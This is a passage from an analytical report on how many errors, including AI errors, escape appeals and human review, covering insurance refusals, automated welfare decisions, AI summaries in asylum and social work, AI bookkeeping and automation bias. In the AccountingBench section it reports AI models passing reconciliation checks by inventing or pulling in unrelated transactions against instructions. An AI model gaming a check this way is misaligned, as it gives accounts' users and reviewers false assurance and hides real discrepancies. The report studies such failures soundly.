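An experiment can narrow the range with fewer assumptions. Suppose the office offers a free adviser to refused claimants chosen at random, and 30% of this group appeal instead of 10%, with half of the appeals succeeding. Every 1,000 refusals now produce 150 reversals and leave 700 unchallenged, so the range is 15% to 85%. The advised group made 200 more appeals than the original group and won 70 more, so the extra appeals succeeded 35% of the time. This suggests that people without help had mostly challenged the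 clearest mistakes. But the error rate may be different among the 700 who did not appeal even with an adviser, and advisers may win some cases by finding new evidence.

### Medicare Advantage refusals

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, and overturned 80.7% of the refusals that people appealed. Applied to KFF's figures, the formula gives a range of 9.3% to 97.8% for the share of refusals that were wrong, or about 380,000 to 4 million refusals. KFF cautions that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the required documents.

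The share of refusals that people challenged rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers still overturned more than 80% of the challenged refusals. If people had challenged the worst refusals first, the success rate should have fallen as they challenged more. The continued high rate suggests that many unchallenged refusals were just as bad, but the evidence is weak because the requests and the insurers' rules also changed over those years.

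KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals appealed. Federal rules required them to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the 2025 range from these figures.

The overturn rates for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) were calculated differently, so the fall does not mean that refusals improved. The 2024 figure pools every appeal, whereas the 2025 figure weights each insurer by its number of members. Kaiser Permanente overturned 40% of appealed refusals in 2025, and its members had appealed against 1.6% of refusals in 2024. An insurer with a low overturn rate whose members rarely appeal has little effect on a pooled rate but can lower one weighted by membership.

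Success rates also vary with the type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which give short-term care after an illness or operation. In June 2024, patients and providers appealed 18% of refusals, and 19 insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals. The same insurers overturned 43% of appealed refusals for rehabilitation facilities, with rates at individual companies ranging from 14% to 86%, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

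Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of the nursing-facility refusals that were appealed. Almost all of those refusals may have been wrong, or the company may have been conceding whatever anyone contested. It has some reason to concede, because any Medicare Advantage refusal it upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. When nearly every appeal succeeds, the results can't be used to tell correct refusals from incorrect ones.

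The inspector general had earlier avoided the selection problem by choosing refusals at random, whether or not anyone had appealed. For the 2022 report, its staff drew 250 refusals of prior authorization that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and discarded the ineligible ones. Coding experts compared each case with Medicare's rules. If medical need was in question, a physician read the records, and a panel of three physicians had to agree before the requested care counted as medically necessary.

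HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or 1,631 of the 12,273 refused that week. A simple random sample of roughly the size it used would have a margin of error of four to five percentage points. By contrast, insurers had overturned about 75% of the refusals that people challenged in 2014–2016, including refusals to pay for care already given. Applying that rate to every refusal would have overestimated the errors almost sixfold, if the two periods were alike.

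According to the same report, insurers refused 1.5 million requests in 2018 and overturned 86,193 of them on appeal, or 5.7%. If the 13% error rate also held in 2018, appeals corrected at most roughly 44% of the wrong refusals (5.7 ÷ 13). The true share was probably lower, because some successful appeals will have relied on new evidence.

The 13% figure depends on a disputed standard. In one case, an insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not first had an x-ray, which Medicare's own rule does not require. The inspector general could not determine whether the agency that runs Medicare would have allowed this requirement. The sample is also from 2019, and insurers' rules and software have changed since.

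### AI's part in the refusals

None of these figures separates refusals that AI influenced from the rest. KFF says that insurers use AI to review requests, and a bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they refuse or approve with it. WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026) says that a 2023 federal rule requires plans to base decisions about medical need on the individual's circumstances, and that AI alone cannot refuse a claim. But requiring a clinician to take part does not show how carefully the clinician reviews each case.

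NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews requests for several insurers, is at the centre of the dispute over AI. It handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the June 2024 data and refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they decided themselves. Insurers later overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that people challenged. HHS OIG took this as a reason to question contractors' training and oversight. The gap between 14% and 11% may also reflect differences in the patients or in the insurers' policies, and it does not show how much any software affected the refusals.

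Patients' families allege in a 2023 class action against UnitedHealth that naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to override doctors' judgment and that the program has a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In 2025, a federal judge allowed contract claims to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

The alleged 90% is the share of challenged refusals that were later reversed, so it estimates v. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are correct and the second means that 0.2% of refusals are appealed, the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The families may still be right about how the company used the program, but to establish an error rate they would need the company's records or a re-examination of unchallenged refusals.

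### Two systems whose decisions the state reopened

Michigan and Australia each eventually reopened a whole class of automated decisions instead of waiting for appeals. Both systems applied fixed rules that people had written, and neither used a language model or any other modern AI. Their error rates therefore don't measure the accuracy of today's AI, but they do show how many wrong decisions can go unchallenged.

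Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' statements with employers' reports, sent questionnaires about any mismatch, and could rule that a claimant had committed fraud if the claimant did not reply. The agency later re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% of them involved no fraud.

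The penalties reached four times the disputed benefit, so people had a strong reason to appeal. But MiDAS sent many questionnaires to online accounts that claimants no longer used. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline for an appeal had passed. The assumption that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal fails when they do not know there is a decision to appeal.

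Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s to 2019, the government took a person's annual income from tax records and often spread it evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from years before.

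Some people did appeal and win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, ruled in several of them that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced refunds for about 470,000 debts. The error was demanding money without sufficient evidence. The government did not establish what each person had earned, and some may have owed something.

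MiDAS's error rate was near the top of the range that appeal results allow, while the rate in the inspector general's sample of Medicare Advantage refusals was near the bottom. An office that knows only its appeal results cannot tell which it resembles. When software makes the decisions, though, finding one error can help reviewers find many others. In the 2022 report, an insurer traced one wrongly refused payment to a programming fault that may have affected 163 others. An office that looks for the cause of the error behind each successful appeal, and then for other files with the same cause, can correct errors that nobody challenged.

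### AI summaries in asylum cases

Researchers can also check an AI system's output directly. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024, in which 60 and then 45 decision-makers used the summaries while 15 others worked without them. Users spent an average of 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts.

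Technical specialists read every summary first and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This figure estimates the drafting error rate by the specialists' standard. Nobody measured how many errors the specialists missed, so the true rate may be higher.

The Home Office also re-checked a sample of the resulting decisions. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion in both groups and attributed none of the failures to the tool, and the evaluation concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality. But specialists had removed the summaries they knew to be faulty before these decisions were made, so the evaluation does not show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary.

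The comparison was also too small to detect a moderate effect. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, and reviewers checked only a sample. If reviewers had checked every case and found that about 7% of decisions failed, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would still have been nearly six percentage points. The tool could have added several wrong decisions per hundred without producing a clear difference between the groups.

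In April 2026, the minister Alex Norris was asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers. He replied that the tool was designed to keep a "human in the loop", according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). But in the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which made them slow to check. About six of the 26 users who answered the survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. According to an earlier ministerial answer in *Asylum*, the department was not yet using the tool operationally.

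A second tool searches and summarises official information about asylum seekers' home countries. *Automating the hostile environment*, by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the Home Office's use of AI, reports that the tool is already available to all decision-makers. The Home Office tested it on 270 cases, with 214 for comparison. Users said it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. This measures satisfaction, and users may be satisfied with an answer if they don't know that a relevant passage is missing.

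Appeals are unlikely to reveal many of these errors. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that applicants are not told when officials use AI tools in their cases. If an AI summary left out a threat from the police, the applicant could be refused and then win on appeal without anyone tracing the mistake to the summary. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that omissions may affect outcomes in ways that are hard to see or predict. The concern is reasonable, although the pilot did not produce evidence that this had happened.

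### AI notes in social work

Social workers in 85 UK local authorities use AI to transcribe and summarise conversations, according to CARE (2026), a Christian charity. An error in a transcript or summary can enter a person's file without any formal decision that the person could appeal. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

The main 2026 study of these tools comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. CASCAIDr (2026), a legal-advice organisation, reports that the Institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland during 2025. Many social workers welcomed the time the tools saved them. The Institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

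The interviews produced examples of harmful errors but no error rate. They could not have produced a reliable one, because social workers can describe only the mistakes they noticed. How closely they check for mistakes probably varies. According to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the study found that they take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the output is. Comparing a random sample of notes with recordings of the conversations would give an error rate that does not depend on what social workers noticed.

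## Financial errors that pass the checks, and what closer scrutiny finds

Accountants check their work more systematically than courts check citations or insurers check refusals. Accounting software compares totals after each entry, a bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank statement each month, and an outside auditor may examine the year's accounts. But most of these checks test whether figures agree with each other, so they can miss a wrong figure that agrees with the rest.

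### What the routine checks compare

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. If an AI enters $5,400 on one side and $4,500 on the other, the software can reject the entry because the totals differ. Reconciliation compares two records of the same transactions, usually the company's ledger and its bank statement, and reveals payments that someone left out or entered twice. In analytical review, an accountant compares a figure with the amount they would expect from last year's accounts or the budget, and investigates if it looks odd.

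A hypothetical company starts the month with $50,000 in cash from its owners. It makes $40,000 of sales, pays $20,000 in wages and spends $6,000 on repairing a van, all in cash. An AI keeps the books and has to decide which account the $6,000 belongs in.

| | Booked to repairs (correct) | Booked to advertising | Booked to equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $64,000 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Equipment | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
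| Wages | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Repairs | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Advertising | $0 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Total debits | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Total credits (owners' money and sales) | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Profit | $14,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |

Debits equal credits in all three versions, and the cash agrees with the bank statement because the company did pay $6,000. Booking the repair to advertising misleads only someone who wants to know what the van costs to run. Booking it to equipment overstates profit by 43% and records an asset the company does not have. The balance sheet still balances because assets and the owners' share are both $6,000 too high.

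Because the bank statement is outside evidence, reconciliation can confirm that the money left the account, but not what it was for. Someone has to read the repair invoice to find that out, and auditors read only a sample of invoices, often chosen by monetary unit sampling, which favours large amounts.

Analytical review might catch repairs wrongly recorded as equipment if the company usually spends $6,000 a month on repairs and the figure suddenly drops to zero. It probably won't if every repair has been recorded that way since the company started using the AI, because the earlier months contain the same mistake.

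### AI as the bookkeeper

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes AccountingBench, a test of how well AI models keep a company's books over a year. Penrose Labs, a New York accounting software company, ran the test with financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. It asked the models to close the books, which means completing and checking the accounts for each month, and compared their results with those of a certified accountant.

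After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. An extra 1% each month would total only 12% over a year, so the models must have done worse in later months than in the first. They put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before working out what the source data meant, then struggled to correct the errors. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected error carries forward. The 15% may understate the problem, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

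The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. Penrose explained that a model can pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up", which it had explicitly told the models not to do. The explanation is second-hand, from comments that quote the company at length and were copied on frontpage, a mirror of a programmers' forum.

An AI can make two financial records agree by inventing an entry. Human bookkeepers sometimes do this too, and accountants call the entry a plug. Suppose the bank shows $3,000 more than the ledger because the AI overlooked a loan from the owner. If the AI invents a $3,000 sale, the records agree, but the accounts now contain a false sale and omit a debt. The AI has also removed the discrepancy that would have led a reviewer to the loan. Reconciliation is therefore weaker evidence that the accounts are correct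 when the AI has to pass the check and can also post entries. A reviewer could still find the plug by asking for the invoice behind the sale.

Some AI errors are easier to detect. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes a test called FinBalance, in which leading models reported balance sheets that didn't match their own entries. Ordinary software can expose this error by recalculating the balance sheet from the entries.

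AccountingBench's results are for models available in 2025. The newer scores come from other tests, most of them run by companies that sell accounting software:

- DualEntry tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 tasks, such as classifying transactions and reconciling bank accounts. The best got 77.3% right, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*.
- DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.7 first with 79.2% and GPT-5.4 second with 77.3%. On 101 tasks, that is a lead of two tasks.
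- In what appears to be a later round, Grok came first but no model exceeded 85%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026).
- Hapke, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the AI Hype*, found that no general-purpose model exceeded 73% on their accounting tasks. They work for Digits, whose own accounting system did better.

Both companies benefit if general-purpose models look unfit for the job. Their tests also use separate tasks, so they can't show whether newer models would still drift over a year of bookkeeping.

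Accountants who work with AI may do much better than AI alone. Public Accountant reports on a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants using AI tools finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality.

### AI as the checker

A company could also use AI to look for errors in finished accounts. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested this by planting errors in the annual financial statements of 43 large US companies. Each altered copy contained one wrong number, usually off by 0.5% to 20%.

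Panda first tried an ordinary program with 15 fixed rules, such as that net income must be the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement. The program raised no false alarms but missed 47% of the 1,942 planted errors. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements but only 14% of those in comparisons between years. At the strictest setting, the size of the error hardly mattered, because the program either checked a figure or didn't.

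Doubling the number of rules to 30 raised the catch rate to 100%, but the program then flagged every correct set of statements too. The extra rules worked only if the data listed every item, which it did not. One rule required spending on equipment to equal all the cash a company had invested, which is false for any company that also buys other businesses.

Panda then gave 14 AI models 105 sets of statements, of which 43 were correct and 62 contained a planted error. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 105. Their catch rate was 100%, but they did not distinguish the correct sets from those with errors.

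In most of the false alarms that Panda examined, the model's arithmetic was correct. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged an error because the statement gave total current assets as $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion was in items that the simplified statement did not list. Panda's instructions may have encouraged such mistakes, because they told the models to check simple sums like this one. Better instructions might produce far fewer false alarms.

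Only Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors without a false alarm. But some planted errors were conspicuous. Adding 0.5% to $532 million, for example, gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a column of whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model caught 49 of the 62 (79%), still with no false alarms. Because the test included only 43 correct sets of statements, the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. If 10 of 1,000 sets contained errors, a checker like this would catch about 8 of those 10 and might also flag about 80 correct sets.

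These results are weak evidence of whether a checker would catch the van repair that the AI booked as equipment. Panda changed one number at a time, whereas that error changes several numbers together and leaves every sum correct. Panda acknowledges that real misstatements often involve coordinated changes, so the test may overestimate how well a checker would do in practice. *AuditBench* comes closer to an audit because it pairs real financial tables with transaction data made for the test, which lets a model compare the statements with the underlying records.

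### Restatements and enforcement cases

When a company finds a serious error in accounts it has already published, it issues a corrected version, called a restatement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes releases about its accounting enforcement cases. Both are useful records of errors that got past a company's own checks, but like the database of court decisions, they include only errors that somebody noticed and acted on.

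*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gives several examples of what this record leaves out. From 2001 to 2014 the SEC issued an average of 54 such releases a year, compared with 220 shareholder class actions for securities fraud. The SEC can't afford to pursue every case, and it describes its list as incomplete. Small companies may escape lawsuits because there is less money to win from them. Some practices stay off the record because nobody knows to look for them. Researchers did not understand until a 2005 study that companies were backdating executives' share options to days when the price was low.

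Errors also enter the record late. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for about 20 years. Even much shorter delays distort trends. Suppose that each year's accounts contain 100 serious errors and that companies discover 20 of them in each of the next five years. At the end of 2027, the record would show 100 errors in the 2022 accounts, 60 in the 2024 accounts and only 20 in the 2026 accounts. The 2026 accounts would seem to contain a fifth as many errors as the 2022 accounts, although both contained 100. We therefore can't conclude much from a low number of restatements so far by companies that have only recently started using AI for their books.

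### Comparing ordinary with close scrutiny

An event that makes people check some accounts more closely can reveal how much ordinary checking misses. Suppose ordinary checks find 4 errors per 1,000 records. Then, for a reason unrelated to the quality of the records, reviewers closely check a comparable group and find 12 per 1,000. If both groups contained errors at the same rate, ordinary checks caught at most 4 of every 12, or one third.

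It is "at most" because close scrutiny also misses some errors. Let e be the number of errors per 1,000 records, s₀ the catch rate of ordinary checks and s₁ the catch rate of close scrutiny. The two counts are e × s₀ and e × s₁. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown e:

s₀/s₁ = 4/12, so s₀ = s₁/3.

| Share of errors that close scrutiny finds | Errors per 1,000 records | Catch rate of ordinary checks |
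|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 33% |
| 75% | 16 | 25% |
| 50% | 24 | 17% |

This comparison puts an upper limit on the ordinary catch rate, which a count of caught errors alone can't do. But the limit of one third depends on both groups having the same error rate to begin with. If the closely checked group started with twice the error rate, the limit would be two thirds.

The limit would also be too low if the close reviewers marked correct records as wrong. If 3 of their 12 findings were false alarms, the ratio would be 4 to 9, or 44%. People must also have finished the work before they knew about the extra scrutiny. Otherwise, they may have taken more care.

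The method also needs many records. With 1,000 in each group, sampling error means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 11% to 100%. The range narrows to between 23% and 48% with 10,000 in each group and the same error rates.

### Arthur Andersen's former clients

Dyck and colleagues applied this method to corporate fraud. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US audit firms, collapsed after the late-2001 accounting scandal at its client Enron, an energy company. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched those clients' accounts for similar fraud.

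The researchers compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited with 2,404 that it had not. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected the collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred this misconduct.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Other companies' rate as a share of former Andersen clients' rate |
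|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities-fraud class actions | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 0.52 |

For restatements, the published ratio implies about 51 cases among the former Andersen clients (14%) and 117 among the others (5%). Dyck and colleagues consider the first two types in the table the most reliable, because new auditors were well placed to find them. Combining these two gives a catch rate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They conclude that ordinary scrutiny exposes at most about a third of corporate frauds, and from this they estimate that 10% of large US public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005. They use "fraud" loosely, since companies settled these cases without a court deciding whether anyone had intended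 to deceive.

The main objection is that Andersen's clients may have behaved worse than other companies from the start. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998–2000 and found no sign of this. But four of the measures count only misconduct that somebody caught. If Andersen had been a lax auditor, its clients could have committed more fraud without having more known cases. The other four are better evidence because they predict manipulation from patterns in a company's accounts, whether or not anyone caught it. These did not show more manipulation among Andersen's clients either. If the clients had nevertheless committed 50% more fraud than other companies, the upper limit on the catch rate would rise from 0.33 to about 0.50.

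The new auditors may also have been unusually willing to call a debatable accounting choice an error, because they could blame it on their disgraced predecessor. If so, some of the extra restatements would reflect a stricter standard rather than hidden misconduct.

Dyck and colleagues' results suggest that much of the extra misconduct found at former Andersen clients would have stayed hidden without the added scrutiny. If the scrutiny had only exposed frauds that would have come out a little later anyway, these companies should have had fewer new cases than others in the following years, but there was no clear difference between the groups from 2004 to 2006.

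Some of the estimates rest on few cases. The ratio for fraud that auditors exposed implies 7 cases among former Andersen clients and 14 among the rest. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises this fraud ratio from 0.29 to 0.59, although the researchers describe their results without certain industries as substantially unchanged. The restatement ratio moves only from 0.34 to 0.36.

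The 10% figure also depends on which ratio is used. About 3.4% of companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing that by 0.33 gives 10%, but dividing it by 0.47, the ratio for class actions, gives 7%. The researchers prefer 0.33 because some class actions concern matters such as price-fixing, which a new auditor would probably not discover. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that one fraud in four came to light and that one large company in seven was involved in fraud.

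Other weaknesses make the estimate of hidden fraud too low. The Enron scandal probably led people to check every company more carefully, which narrows the gap between the groups. A study that the researchers cite found that in about a quarter of cases, the Andersen partner in charge moved to the new audit firm and kept the client.

The finding that ordinary scrutiny missed at least two thirds of this misconduct seems fairly strong for restatements and weaker for the other types. The figure is not a reliable estimate for AI errors. People who commit fraud try to hide it, so reviewers might catch a larger share of honest mistakes. The restatement count also leaves out clerical errors, which are among the mistakes an AI bookkeeper is likely to make.

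### One equation for the error and one for its detection

Sudden scandals are rare, but reviewers differ in skill all the time. The economist Jonathan Feinstein used such differences in a method he called detection-controlled estimation, which he published in 1990. It uses two equations, one for the probability that a record contains an error and one for the probability that a reviewer catches an error that is there. For record i,

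P(recorded error) = P(error, given xᵢ) × P(caught, given zᵢ).

xᵢ stands for whatever affects the chance of an error, such as the transaction's complexity, and zᵢ for whatever affects the chance of catching it, such as the reviewer's experience. The researcher looks for the values that make the observed pattern of caught errors most likely.

This works reliably only if something in zᵢ changes the chance of detection without changing the chance of an error. If an office gives each of three reviewers 1,000 records chosen at random, all three batches should contain about the same number of errors. If Ana then finds 20 errors, Ben 40 and Carla 60, Ben's catch rate is about twice Ana's, and Carla's is about three times Ana's.

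If Carla catches every error, 6% of the records are wrong and the three reviewers catch 67% of the errors on average. If she catches only 60%, 10% of the records are wrong and the average catch rate is 40%. Like the comparison with close scrutiny, this one gives the ratios between the reviewers' catch rates but not the rates themselves. To estimate those, the researcher has to assume something about the best reviewer or about the exact shape of the two equations, and the data may not be enough to test that assumption.

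If the office had sent Carla the most complicated records, even the ratios would be unreliable, because she might have found more errors just because her records contained more of them.

Feinstein applied the method to US tax returns, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a version of it to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS audits a random sample of individual returns, but its examiners still miss some unreported income, especially where no employer or bank has reported the payment. Some examiners find more than others on similar returns. The IRS uses these differences to estimate what the rest missed, and adds that amount to what the examiners found. It projected a total gap of $696 billion for the 2022 tax year, although the method applies only to part of that sum.

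The adjustment can't be trusted for income that even the best examiners rarely find, because comparing examiners can't show how much all of them missed. In 2021 John Guyton and four other economists argued that random audits miss much of the evasion by the richest taxpayers, who can use offshore accounts and complicated business structures.

Researchers have also used two-equation models to study corporate fraud. Dyck and colleagues report that one such study estimated a 10% to 15% probability that a newly listed company engages in fraud, and that another found accounting misconduct in 15% of companies. Both are close to their own estimate of 10%. But a more elaborate economic model of accounting manipulation estimated that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with a 6% chance of detection. The difference comes partly from a broader definition of misconduct and probably partly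 from the models' assumptions.

### Using these methods on AI-assisted books

A researcher using the scrutiny method would need an event that made people re-check some AI-assisted accounts for reasons unrelated to their quality. For example, if an accounting firm closed one office because the lease ran out, and new accountants re-examined the books of all that office's clients, the comparison with clients of the other offices could be fair. A scandal about one AI product would be a poor choice because reviewers would check that product's customers most closely, and those customers may really have more errors. The accounts in both groups would also have to come from the same version of the AI, since an update could change the drafting error rate.

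Detection-controlled estimation would suit an accounting firm that assigns reviewers to AI-drafted entries at random. Changes in the reviewers' workload could also help with the estimate. If the AI drafts entries overnight in the same way however busy the next day is, a busy day lowers the chance of catching an error without affecting the chance of making one. This would not hold for entries that a hurried employee had prompted the AI to write.

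In either case, the firm would have to record which entries the AI drafted and who reviewed them, including entries where the reviewer found no errors. The reviewers would also need to check the invoices. If they all compared only totals, the most careful reviewer would be no more likely than the least careful to find a van repair recorded as equipment, and both methods would miss it.

None of the studies described here applied either method to AI-assisted work. Dyck and colleagues studied misconduct from around the turn of the century, and the tax-gap estimates do not separate returns prepared with AI from other returns. Penrose and Panda tested AI, but both had correct figures to compare against, which an ordinary company checking its own books does not have.

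## Why reviewers let errors through

Comparing reviewers or levels of scrutiny can show how many errors people miss, but not why. The reason matters because organisations often respond to concerns about AI errors by promising that a person will review everything. To stop an error, a reviewer has to look at the document, check the part or source that reveals the error, recognise it, and get it corrected. If any one of these steps usually fails, most errors will get through, however well the other steps go. For example, a caseworker who compares a random 30% of decisions with the payslips will catch at most about 30% of the errors that only a payslip reveals.

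### Four ways a review can fail

People can sign a document without reading it. In 2026 Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 after both sides in a civil case filed AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent cases. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), she wrote that the case showed the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel". Local counsel are lawyers admitted to a particular court who act there alongside a firm from elsewhere.

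Reviewers who do read the document may check the wrong part of it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes a US state where experienced caseworkers re-checked food-assistance cases before payment. They checked only income, which took less than five minutes a case, so they could not be expected to notice a wrong rent figure. Checking only that a cited court case exists has the same weakness. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking an AI research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence and getting a real case that does not support the answer.

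A reviewer who does not know a rule may not notice that a draft misstates it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave caseworkers difficult but realistic questions about food-assistance rules. The caseworkers averaged about four years of experience, yet those who worked without AI got only 49% right.

A reviewer may also reach the right answer and then abandon it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate, and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. The AI was right in some of the 560, so the experts must have given way to more than 7% of its wrong estimates. In another 29 assessments, correct AI advice led them to fix a mistake. Under time pressure they did not give way more often, but when they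 did, their estimates were further from the truth.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for this tendency to accept a computer's output despite contrary evidence, which researchers first described in aviation. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed automation bias to limited attention. People give less of their attention to work that a machine seems to be handling well.

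Gosciak and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the work discussed here. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles and asked each of them 45 multiple-choice questions. They randomly assigned 31 to work alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

Two other studies involved doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of them, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues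 showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Reviewers | Comparison | Correct in the comparison | Correct with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 caseworkers | No AI suggestion | 38% on the questions concerned | About 20% |
| 44 physicians | Error-free AI advice | 84.9% (average score) | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
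| Radiologists, inexperienced | Correct AI ratings | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | Correct AI ratings | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did about as well as if they had guessed at random among the four or five options. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because a wrong suggestion also cut accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions, which at least 75% of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. However, only four of the questions tested were easy. The caseworkers also could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, as their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

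The chatbot still helped caseworkers overall. A correct suggestion raised accuracy from 38% to 73% on the same questions, and even caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots scored 8 percentage points higher on average than those working alone. An office that looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement, even though its staff answered wrongly about four times in five when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so a caseworker with time to check the policy manual might do much better.

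The physicians' scores fell less, partly because the table averages all six cases. If the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the altered ones by about 28 points, twice the adjusted difference of 14 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Everyone in the trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

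Some professionals resist wrong output much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial by the developers of an AI system for reading lung tissue. Eight pathologists examined the same cases with and without the system. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers found only 12 in which a pathologist had adopted its error to harmful effect. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have misread some of those cases even without the AI.

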